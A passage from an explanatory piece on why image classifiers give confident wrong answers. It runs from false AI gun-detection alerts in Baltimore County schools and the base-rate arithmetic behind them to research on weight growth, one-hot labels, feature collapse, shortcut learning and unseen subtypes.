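The police had also received the correction, but it got lost as people passed the alert along. One of the three people who cancelled the alert at 7:06 represented the police department, yet according to the lawsuit, a dispatcher sent officers at 7:21. The principal's report had reached the precinct through the school's officer, outside the system that recorded the cancellation. The lawsuit says the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns.

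The inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported. The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. These changes address the failure that put the students in danger, though they would not make the detector more accurate.

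### Why almost every alert is false

Real guns are so rare at schools that even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is:

real guns detected ÷ (real guns detected + false alerts)

Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras and each produces one false alert every 1,000 days, a rate invented for this example. The district would get seven false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year. If one real gun also appeared each year and the software always detected it, only one alert in 2,556 would be real, or about 0.04%.

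This imaginary detector is excellent by most standards. If each camera checked one image per second, it would process 86.4 million images for every false alert. Reducing the false alert rate tenfold would leave about 256 false alerts a year across all cameras, but more than 99% of all alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be real, each camera could produce only one false alert every 7,000 years.

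The invented rate seems roughly the right size. Baltimore County says it has connected over 7,000 cameras, although the inspector general counted 9,500. The students' lawyer claims 12 false positives a day, which would be 4,380 a year. He is not neutral, and he may be counting alerts that Omnilert's staff discard before the district sees them.

The inspector general's figures are more useful. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that remained required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to such a call. (The match with the invented example is a coincidence.)

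The lawsuit goes further, alleging that over 99% of the district's alerts were false. This overstates the finding, as Matthews points out, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Flagging a convincing replica is reasonable even if nobody needs to call the police.

Because real guns are so rare, an alert is very weak evidence that anyone is in danger, though it is still a reason to look at the image. A principal who knew these figures would have expected the alert to be false even before reading the cancellation.

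### Alarms get noticed, and misses often don't

False alarms have disrupted other schools besides Kenwood. In November 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Students had to move while officers searched the building and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A competing system, ZeroEyes, misidentified a middle school student's clarinet as a weapon, which sent the school into lockdown, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

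The clarinet and crisps cases suggest that these systems have trouble with harmless objects in people's hands, but two cases can't establish how common that is. The thousands of alerts that Baltimore County staff have received since 2023 would be much better evidence. Sorting them by object would show which confusions recur, and engineers could then test for those. News coverage favours the few false alarms that ended with police or a lockdown, so it is a poor guide to how often the software errs, though a better one to where procedures fail. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent the students, recommends that districts publish errors and outcomes.

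Even a complete log of alerts would leave out the guns that the software missed. If a district's log contains one real gun in a year, the software may have caught the only gun that appeared on camera, or it may have missed nine others. If the software misses a gun that a student carries past a camera and never uses, probably nobody will learn of the error.

The misses that become public are mostly those that end in violence. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running at the school but did not detect his pistol. The company told Undark that he had not brandished it in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If so, the classifier made no wrong decision,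 because it never received an image of the gun.

A student injured in the Antioch High School shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026. His complaint quotes a school district spokesman as saying that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Neither this quote nor the other public statements establish whether the gun was out of sight or visible but too small in the image to recognise. Only the second would be a failure of the classifier.

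Undark also describes a 2022 case in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife through an entrance scanner made by another company, Evolv. Police said he later attacked a classmate with it. This miss, too, became widely known because someone was hurt.

This imbalance can push people towards the wrong fix. After a run of embarrassing false alarms, a school district may want a higher threshold. This could make the software miss more real guns, just as Ford's strict threshold for emergency braking made its cars less likely to respond to a stopped vehicle. The district would see fewer false alarms within weeks, but it might not discover the extra misses until someone fired a gun.

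## Why can a classifier be certain about an ambiguous input?

A classifier gives an ambiguous input a low confidence score only if the input's features are near a decision boundary. How near they must be depends on the network's last layer, and ordinary training tends to shrink that distance.

### The width of the low-confidence zone

Take a classifier with only two classes, "pedestrian" and "vehicle". Its confidence depends on the gap between the two logits, which is zero on the boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The rate of growth is the norm, or length, of the difference between the two classes' lists of weights. Therefore:

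confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−norm × distance))

Confidence reaches 0.9 when norm × distance equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.197. It therefore stays below 0.9 only within 2.197 ÷ norm units of the boundary on each side. That distance is 1.10 units for a norm of 2 and 0.11 units for a norm of 20.

| Distance from the boundary | Confidence with norm 2 | Confidence with norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
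| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.998 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | above 0.999999 |

Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the decision boundary where it was, so the original and scaled classifiers give every input the same label. An engineer who checked only accuracy could not tell them apart.

Suppose the features of ambiguous inputs are spread evenly over one unit on each side of the boundary. With a norm of 2, all of these inputs get a confidence below 0.9, so a system with that threshold would refer them all to a person. With a norm of 20, about 89% of them score above 0.9 and pass. If these inputs are equally likely to have either label, about 44% of all the ambiguous inputs become confident errors.

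Large features have the same effect as large weights. Pearce and colleagues write each logit as the product of the norm of the class's weights, the norm of the features, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Doubling either norm doubles the logit and halves the width of the zone where the classifier is uncertain.

### Why training makes the zone thinner

Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the labelled class. The loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 as the softmax value rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but it never reaches zero because the softmax value never reaches one.

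If the boundary puts every training example on the correct side, scaling up all the weights raises the classifier's confidence in every correct label and lowers the loss. This holds however large the weights already are, so no finite weights minimize the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent makes the norm of its weights grow without limit. Gradient descent is the standard method of repeatedly stepping in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The norm grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Meanwhile, the boundary turns towards the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples, which can improve accuracy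 on new inputs even after the training errors have gone.

They also trained a deep network for far longer than usual on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tracked its performance on validation images, which it did not train on.

| Passes through the training data | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training errors | Validation errors | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
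| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes, but its average loss more than doubled because it became more confident in the mistakes that remained. Dividing the loss by the share of errors gives a rough upper limit for the average loss on a wrong label, which rose from 4.2 after 50 passes to 13.3 after 4,000. The true average is somewhat lower because correct labels also contribute to the loss. At a loss of 13.3, the network gives the correct class a probability of about one in half a million.

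Soudry and colleagues advise developers to decide when to stop training by watching the error rate rather than the validation loss. This is sensible if only the predicted labels matter, but it is poor advice for a system that requests help when its confidence is low. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points while its validation loss rose by half.

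The proof covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deep networks, such as training only one layer. The experiment also left out weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that gives the loss a finite minimum. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2025) describes a similar opposition in the features, where cross-entropy drives them outward and the classes apart while a penalty on their norm pulls them back. Penalising only the features does not cap confidence, because the last layer's weights can grow to compensate.

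### One-hot labels

When annotators disagree, dataset builders usually keep only the most common label and store it as a one-hot target, which gives that class probability one and every other class zero. If seven of ten annotators call a shape a pedestrian and three call it a shadow, a soft target would record 0.7 and 0.3 instead. The choice of target changes which output has the lowest loss.

| Probability the network gives to "pedestrian" | Loss with the one-hot target | Loss with the 0.7/0.3 target |
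|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.073 |

The loss with the soft target is lowest when the network outputs 0.7, a logit gap of only 0.85. If the target is one-hot, a network that already gives the appropriate answer of 0.7 can still lower its loss by becoming more certain, and no finite logit gap minimizes the loss.

One-hot targets do not always have this effect. If the training data contain many similar shapes with conflicting labels, and the network cannot distinguish them, its best output is still the average of their labels. But a large network can often fit each image separately, as the one with no training errors did. It can then move towards certainty on every example, including those whose label could almost as easily have been different. Majority voting makes this easier by removing the conflicting labels that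 would have limited the network's certainty.

This may partly explain why Singh and Pakrashi found only a weak link between networks' uncertainty and people's disagreement. Lost features could also weaken the link, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

### Confidence far from the training data

Other inputs are ambiguous because the training data contained nothing like them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type, can become almost certain about such inputs. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many image networks apply it after each layer.

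A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, each logit changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it along a straight line away from zero. This line cannot return to a region it has left, and the number of regions is finite, so it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gap between the logit with the highest rate of increase and the others grows without limit.

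Suppose that in this last region the logits of two classes are 0.5 × factor + 3 and 0.3 × factor + 4. At a factor of 5 the classes tie, and confidence is 50%. It rises to 95% at a factor of 20 and to 99.99% at a factor of 50.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is true of almost any trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs.

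Hein and colleagues tested how much protection the limited range of pixel values gives. They scaled up images of random noise until networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, and networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence. Valid pixel values therefore don't guarantee low confidence, although a working camera would rarely produce such images.

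Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fixed number, cannot prevent high confidence far from the training data, because scaling the input by a larger factor offsets the division. Combining several networks may not help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to groups of ReLU networks and finds that their measures of uncertainty level off at a fixed value far from the data. In contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

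### Do real images behave this way?

Pearce and colleagues object that scaling is a poor model of unfamiliar images, since a digit with brighter pixels is still a digit. They argue that the later layers of a deep network filter for patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations. Its features then have a small norm or point away from every class's weights, either of which tends to lower confidence.

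To test this, they trained a network on digits of 9 by 9 black or white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence contained digit-like shapes, as expected if the network acts as a filter. In another experiment, they fixed the last layer's weights in different arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digits. Accuracy was above 99% every time. When the classes' weights were evenly spread, using confidence to separate digits from pictures of clothing scored 98.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Three poor arrangements scored between 69.5% and 73.6%. Ordinary training produced weights close to the even arrangement and scored 98.6%.

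*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) supports this view. It reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. This is reassuring when the classes are equally common, because that guess is then uncertain. But if 99% of the training images showed no gun, the guess would be a confident "no gun".

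The two camps differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 85.0% when its confidence was used to separate its own test images from house numbers. Pearce and colleagues report an average of 85.4% for networks trained on the same photographs and tested against four other collections. These scores are far better than guessing, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, Hein's network also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Its average confidence was 95% on the familiar images and 80% on the house numbers, which is lower but still high. These networks were trained with weight decay, so that penalty alone did not solve the problem.

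Classifiers make more confident errors on unfamiliar inputs that resemble their training data. Hein's digit network had an average confidence of 49% on grey photographs, 65% on clothing and 82% on handwritten letters. Extra training on noise cut its confidence to 24% on clothing but only to 75% on letters.

Pearce's filter also offers little protection when an image contains strong patterns from two classes, such as an image of a person pushing a bicycle. Suppose the features have a norm of 20, each class's weights have a norm of 1, and the cosines between them are 0.6 for "bicycle" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". The logits are then 12 and 8. If these are the only two classes, "bicycle" gets 98% confidence, even though the difference in fit is fairly small.

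### Current vision models

Many newer image networks are transformers, which differ from the networks in Hein's theorem. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that vision and language models often use layer normalisation or a close variant, which rescales each input's features to a standard size. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that if this step comes just before the output, the features stay within fixed limits for every input. The logits then cannot grow without limit, so Hein's argument does not apply.

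The limits on confidence are too loose to be of much practical use. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) gives a bound on the normalised features before any learned rescaling: their squared norm is at most the number of features. With 768 features, a common size, the norm can reach 27.7. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has a norm of 1, the logit gap can also reach 27.7, and confidence can exceed 99.999999%.

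Only experiments can show how often that happens, and recent ones partly support each side. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared older convolutional networks with a fine-tuned vision transformer. For both, scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting misclassifications of familiar kinds of images. On images further from the training data, scores based on the geometry of the features did better for the convolutional networks. For the transformer, two scores that use gradients or the structure of the features were consistently competitive.

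*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) also finds useful information in a vision transformer's outputs, which tend to lie further from the typical output for the class when an image is wrongly labelled or unfamiliar. However, *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still give a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar images.

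Pearce's account therefore seems to describe the average unfamiliar image better, but Hein's warning still applies to the rare exceptions. A safety-critical system has to be designed for those exceptions, since one confident error can cause an accident. None of these comparisons was designed to test images with strong evidence for two classes, which are the harder case for a car or a weapon.

### Wrong labels close to ordinary inputs

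A network can be highly confident about an image even when a small change to the pixels would change its label. Confidence depends on distance in the space of features, and a network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Hein and colleagues altered test images by changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range (three tenths for digits). Their ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 99.9% on the altered images, because the small pixel changes had moved the features past the low-confidence region and into another region of high confidence.

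A natural check is to add random noise to an image and see whether the label changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, explain why this check can miss the danger. Suppose that an image lies at distance *d* from a flat boundary, and that someone adds random noise of size up to *r*, where *r* is larger than *d*. If the image consists of *n* numbers, then

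chance of crossing the boundary ≤ ½ × (1 − *d*² ÷ *r*²)^(*n* ÷ 2)

When *r* is ten times *d*, this limit is 49.5% in two dimensions. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, it is about one in ten million. In so many dimensions, a random step is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Typically, only about 1/55 of the step's length (one divided by the square root of 3,072) is towards or away from the boundary.

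The researchers checked this on trained networks. For each image, they searched for a small deliberate change that produced a wrong label. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. They counted the image as flipped if any of these random changes changed its label.

| Test images | Share with a nearby wrong label | Flipped by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
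|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet, ResNet50 network) | 94.2% | not reported | not reported | 2.5% |

The noise columns cover only images with a nearby wrong label, and the figures for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs are medians over pairs of classes. Noise at ten times the size changed the labels of far more of the small images than the formula allows for a flat boundary. Real boundaries may be curved, or the search may have missed closer wrong labels. The overall pattern still fits the theory, and noise was least effective on the largest images, which have the most dimensions.

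Adding noise during training did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy considerably without making the networks much less vulnerable to deliberate changes. Normalisation also does not guarantee that an input is a safe distance from a wrong label. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs normalised networks in which an exponentially small change to an input can produce a wrong label, although trained networks may do better than these specially built examples.

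Random noise is fairly similar to the grain from a real sensor, so these results suggest that grain is unlikely to push an input across the boundary. They are much less reassuring about a person turning sideways, a low sun or a hand held at an unusual angle. These changes alter many pixels in a coordinated way, so the mathematics of random steps doesn't show that they are likely to miss the boundary.

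## How do different objects come to look the same to a network?

A classifier's low confidence near a decision boundary helps only with inputs whose features fall there. If the network gives an input nearly the same features as thousands of ordinary examples from another class, those features can lie outside the low-confidence zone, and the classifier can confidently choose the wrong class. This can happen even when its confidence matches its accuracy on average.

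### Bicycles and people with the same features

Suppose a car's network gives identical features to 1,000 inputs, of which 980 show bicycles and 20 show people. Every later step uses only those features, so all 1,000 inputs get the same label and confidence.

If the network gives "bicycle" a probability of *q*, its average cross-entropy loss over these inputs is

−0.98 × ln(*q*) − 0.02 × ln(1 − *q*)

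The loss is 0.149 when *q* is 0.90, 0.098 when *q* is 0.98 and 0.139 when *q* is 0.999. It is lowest at 0.98, the true share of bicycles. A well-trained classifier will therefore label every input "bicycle" with 98% confidence. It will be perfectly calibrated, because 98% of those labels will be correct, but it will mislabel all 20 people with the same confidence.

Recalibration can replace 0.98 with another number, but that number must be the same for all 1,000 inputs. Layers added after the merge can't separate the inputs either. The car's action can still change if the decision accounts for how bad each error is. If missing a person is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should respond to all of these inputs as if they were people, although it would then respond needlessly to 49 bicycles for every person. To tell the two apart, the car needs another sensor, a different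 network, or a check that reads earlier layers, where the inputs may still differ.

In practice, different objects rarely produce exactly the same features. A later layer can amplify a small difference between them if that difference is larger than the ordinary variation between images and using it helped reduce error during training.

### Why training discards differences

The loss compares the network's outputs with the training labels, so it rewards only differences that help predict those labels. If the training set puts ridden and pushed bicycles under one label, the loss is the same whether or not the features record where the person is. The network may still keep that information, but only by accident.

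Discarding information is also how a network learns to generalise. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2024) uses its title to describe a desirable effect: a network gives the same features to things that play the same role in its task. Two patches of grass, for example, should get the same features even though their pixels differ. The paper demonstrates the effect with artificial sentences made from 1,200 words, split into three groups of interchangeable words, such as vegetables and dairy products. Networks that classified new sentences perfectly gave nearly identical features to all the words in a group.

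When some words were rare and training examples were few, a network whose features failed to merge properly classified only 45% of new sentences correctly. Adding a normalisation step restored the merging and raised accuracy to 100%. Merging is therefore harmful only when the inputs need different treatment, and the loss can penalise it only if the labels distinguish those inputs.

Some differences disappear because of the network's design. Many image networks downsample, keeping only some of the values from one layer for the next. If a network keeps every second value, starting with the first, a row of pixels with brightness 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and a row with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1, 1. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) identifies this loss of fine detail as a source of merged features. Real networks usually blend neighbouring values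 as well, so the loss is seldom as complete as in this example.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

In most of the literature on uncertainty, "feature collapse" means that a network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. An ordinary network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line. This placed a point far from both clusters on top of one of them, so no method that uses only the features could detect that the point was unusual.

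They then tested networks whose output layer, a Gaussian process, becomes less certain as features move away from those of the training examples. The networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the test was whether their uncertainty could separate those photographs from pictures of house numbers. Some of the networks were constrained to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs.

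| Method | Constraint | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Separation from house numbers (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | No | 93.6% | 49.8% |
| SV-DKL | Yes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| GPDNN | No | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| GPDNN | Yes | 95.6% | 95.8% |

The first network performed within about two percentage points of its rivals on the task itself, but it was no better than chance at recognising foreign images, scoring 49.8%. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not fully explain their better results. The training objective for these Gaussian process layers also contains a penalty that directly pushes features together. Ordinary softmax classifiers have no such penalty, so the 49.8% is probably not typical of them.

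The constraint has a precise form:

*L* × distance between inputs ≤ distance between features ≤ *U* × distance between inputs

When *L* is above zero, the lower limit prevents two different inputs from having identical features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the pixels from causing a huge change in the features, which was the danger with deliberately altered images.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, found similar merging in more ordinary networks. They trained several on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. In two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the features of many clothing images fell among those of the digits. In a ResNet-18 with the distance constraint, the two groups did not overlap. The softmax output did not reliably identify unfamiliar images, because networks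 trained on the same data could give the same image anything from low to high uncertainty.

Developers cannot detect merged features by checking accuracy. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with a small artificial data set on which networks with and without merged features perform equally well.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the remedy's benefit to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also warns that keeping features irrelevant to the task can do harm. For instance, forcing a network to record colour made it worse at recognising coloured digits unlike those in its training set.

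The numerical distance between two images also may not match how much they differ in meaning. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for features that reflect differences in meaning, but the usual techniques limit how much each layer stretches or shrinks numerical distances. A distant pedestrian occupies few pixels, so removing her may change an image less than a passing cloud does. A network could stay within these limits and still place sunny and cloudy roads farther apart than empty and occupied ones.

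### What survives inside a class

Once a network makes no more errors on its training examples, further training tends to draw the features of all examples with the same label towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, two kinds of object that share a label would have identical features.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, show that the literal reading is often wrong. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Its features formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. The researchers split the clusters automatically, without using the original labels, and trained a simple classifier on the result. It recognised the ten original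 classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

If someone discovers in time that a network dangerously treats different objects as the same, retraining its last layer with better labels may be enough to fix the problem. Until then, the last layer of the classifier already in use will still give aeroplanes and dogs the same label.

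The finding is also weakest for similar objects. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 natural groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a related collection. Within the vehicle group, the network separated buses and trains from bicycles but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. The hidden structure did not appear at all in VGG networks. Telling a person riding a bicycle from a person pushing one is probably more like telling bicycles from motorcycles than telling aeroplanes from dogs.

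Compression also seems to make features less useful for new tasks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured the effective dimension of each class's features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the features and fitted a new last layer to the classes of CIFAR-100. Across five types of network, the correlation between dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95.

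They then compared pairs of published weights for 20 popular image networks. Their measures of compression correctly predicted which weights in a pair would do better on other image collections in 73% of comparisons. The weights with higher accuracy on the original task did better in only 37%. The experiment measured how well features transfer, not how often a classifier makes confident errors. The researchers suspect a link with shortcut learning but leave it to future work.

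### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label refers to. A network that relies on one computes similar features for everything that contains the pattern and may ignore the object itself.

Standard image collections contain many such patterns. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 still made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, though people could not recognise anything in what remained. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. Because these patterns are real regularities of the collections, ordinary test images contain them too, so a high test score does not reveal the problem.

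The best-studied shortcut in medicine concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and measured the network's performance separately on cases with and without them.

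The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A warning would be most useful for untreated patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

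An AUC of 0.77 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the network had learned something about the disease as well as the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that drains affect confidence: in two collections of X-rays, the softmax value for pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the disease. Scores would therefore tend to be too high for recovering patients who still have a drain and too low for untreated patients who don't have one yet.

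The gap in AUC between images with and without drains varies a good deal between studies. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a classifier using image features from MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and reports. That classifier was overconfident in both groups.

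Some of this variation may come from poor labels. Pedersen and colleagues examined five X-rays and found a drain in three that the data set listed as having none. The diagnoses in the same collection are uncertain too, because software extracted them from written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label, so it repeats its main test on X-rays in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

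Models can at least partly avoid the shortcut of using chest tubes to detect pneumothorax. The model in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) performed about as well on X-rays without chest tubes as on the whole test set, while the other models in the comparison lost between 5.3% and 8.8% of their AUC.

### Hidden and unseen subtypes

A class can contain a difficult subtype even without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those in the cervical region of the hip and 90.0% of those a radiologist described as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases but, by rough arithmetic, about seven of the twelve the network missed. The counts are small, but a test set labeled only "fracture" and "no fracture" would not have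 revealed the pattern.

The network had at least seen such fractures in training. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied what happens when a network meets a new subtype of a known class. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and "animal" from birds and cats, and then meet a ship and a deer. The correct label for each is on the network's list, so the missing-class problem does not arise.

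They tested this on four sources of images with up to five types of network. The largest test had 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes used in training and another 3,872 held back from it. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, which used a ResNet-18.

| Images | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, new subtypes | Confidence, familiar subtypes | Confidence, new subtypes |
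|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| BREEDS, man-made objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

On new subtypes from ImageNet, the network was wrong about 39% of the time, yet its average confidence was 82%. Su and colleagues also damaged familiar images with noise, blur and similar effects until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images and 9.9 on the new subtypes, so it was more sensitive to image damage than to clear images of unfamiliar subtypes.

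The features suggest why. Su and colleagues scored each image by its distance from the average features of the nearest training class. Images of new subtypes should have scored higher than familiar ones if their features were unusual. But in random pairs of one new and one familiar image, the new one scored higher only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly less often than chance. The network, trained only on broad labels, had apparently merged the new subtypes with the old. This is consistent with the surviving clusters in Yang's experiment, because there every subtype had been present during training and most pairs of subtypes had little in common.

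Variety in the training data helped. On ImageNet, overconfidence was worst for classes with few training subtypes and mild for well-covered classes such as dogs, which had 117. In a controlled test, Su and colleagues kept the number of images per class fixed and varied only the number of subtypes. Calibration error on new subtypes rose by 31 points after training on one subtype, but by 23 points after training on four. A thousand pictures of people in many postures and with many kinds of luggage should therefore help a car's classifier more than a thousand pictures of people walking.

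Pretraining on a large collection of photographs also helped, cutting the increase on ImageNet from 19.2 points to 12.8. Pearce and colleagues saw feature overlap almost disappear after such pretraining, but they tested on unrelated images, which are an easier test than new members of a known class. Most of the networks in the table would look better than they deserve next to commercial networks trained on narrower data, and worse than they deserve next to the many that started from broad pretraining.

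### Classes without a clear border

Better features cannot solve every case, because people could not consistently draw the borders between some sets of classes. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Kamberov, formalizes this problem. Kamberov calls two inputs doppelgängers if people cannot tell them apart in a given situation. He considers a classification problem well defined only if some classifier uses every label at least once and never gives different labels to two doppelgängers.

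Suppose people cannot see a difference in brightness of less than 2%, and 71 lamps stand in a row, each 1% brighter than the one before. Nobody can tell neighbouring lamps apart, yet the last is about twice as bright as the first. If a classifier labels the first lamp "dim" and the last one "bright", then somewhere in the row it must give different labels to two neighbouring lamps that look the same, however it was trained. In general, Kamberov proves that a classification problem is well defined only if the inputs fall into at least as many separate groups as there are labels, with no such chain leading from one group to another.

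Traffic contains similar chains. A film of someone getting on a bicycle starts with a pedestrian and ends with a cyclist, but at a high enough frame rate, the change from each frame to the next is too small to see.

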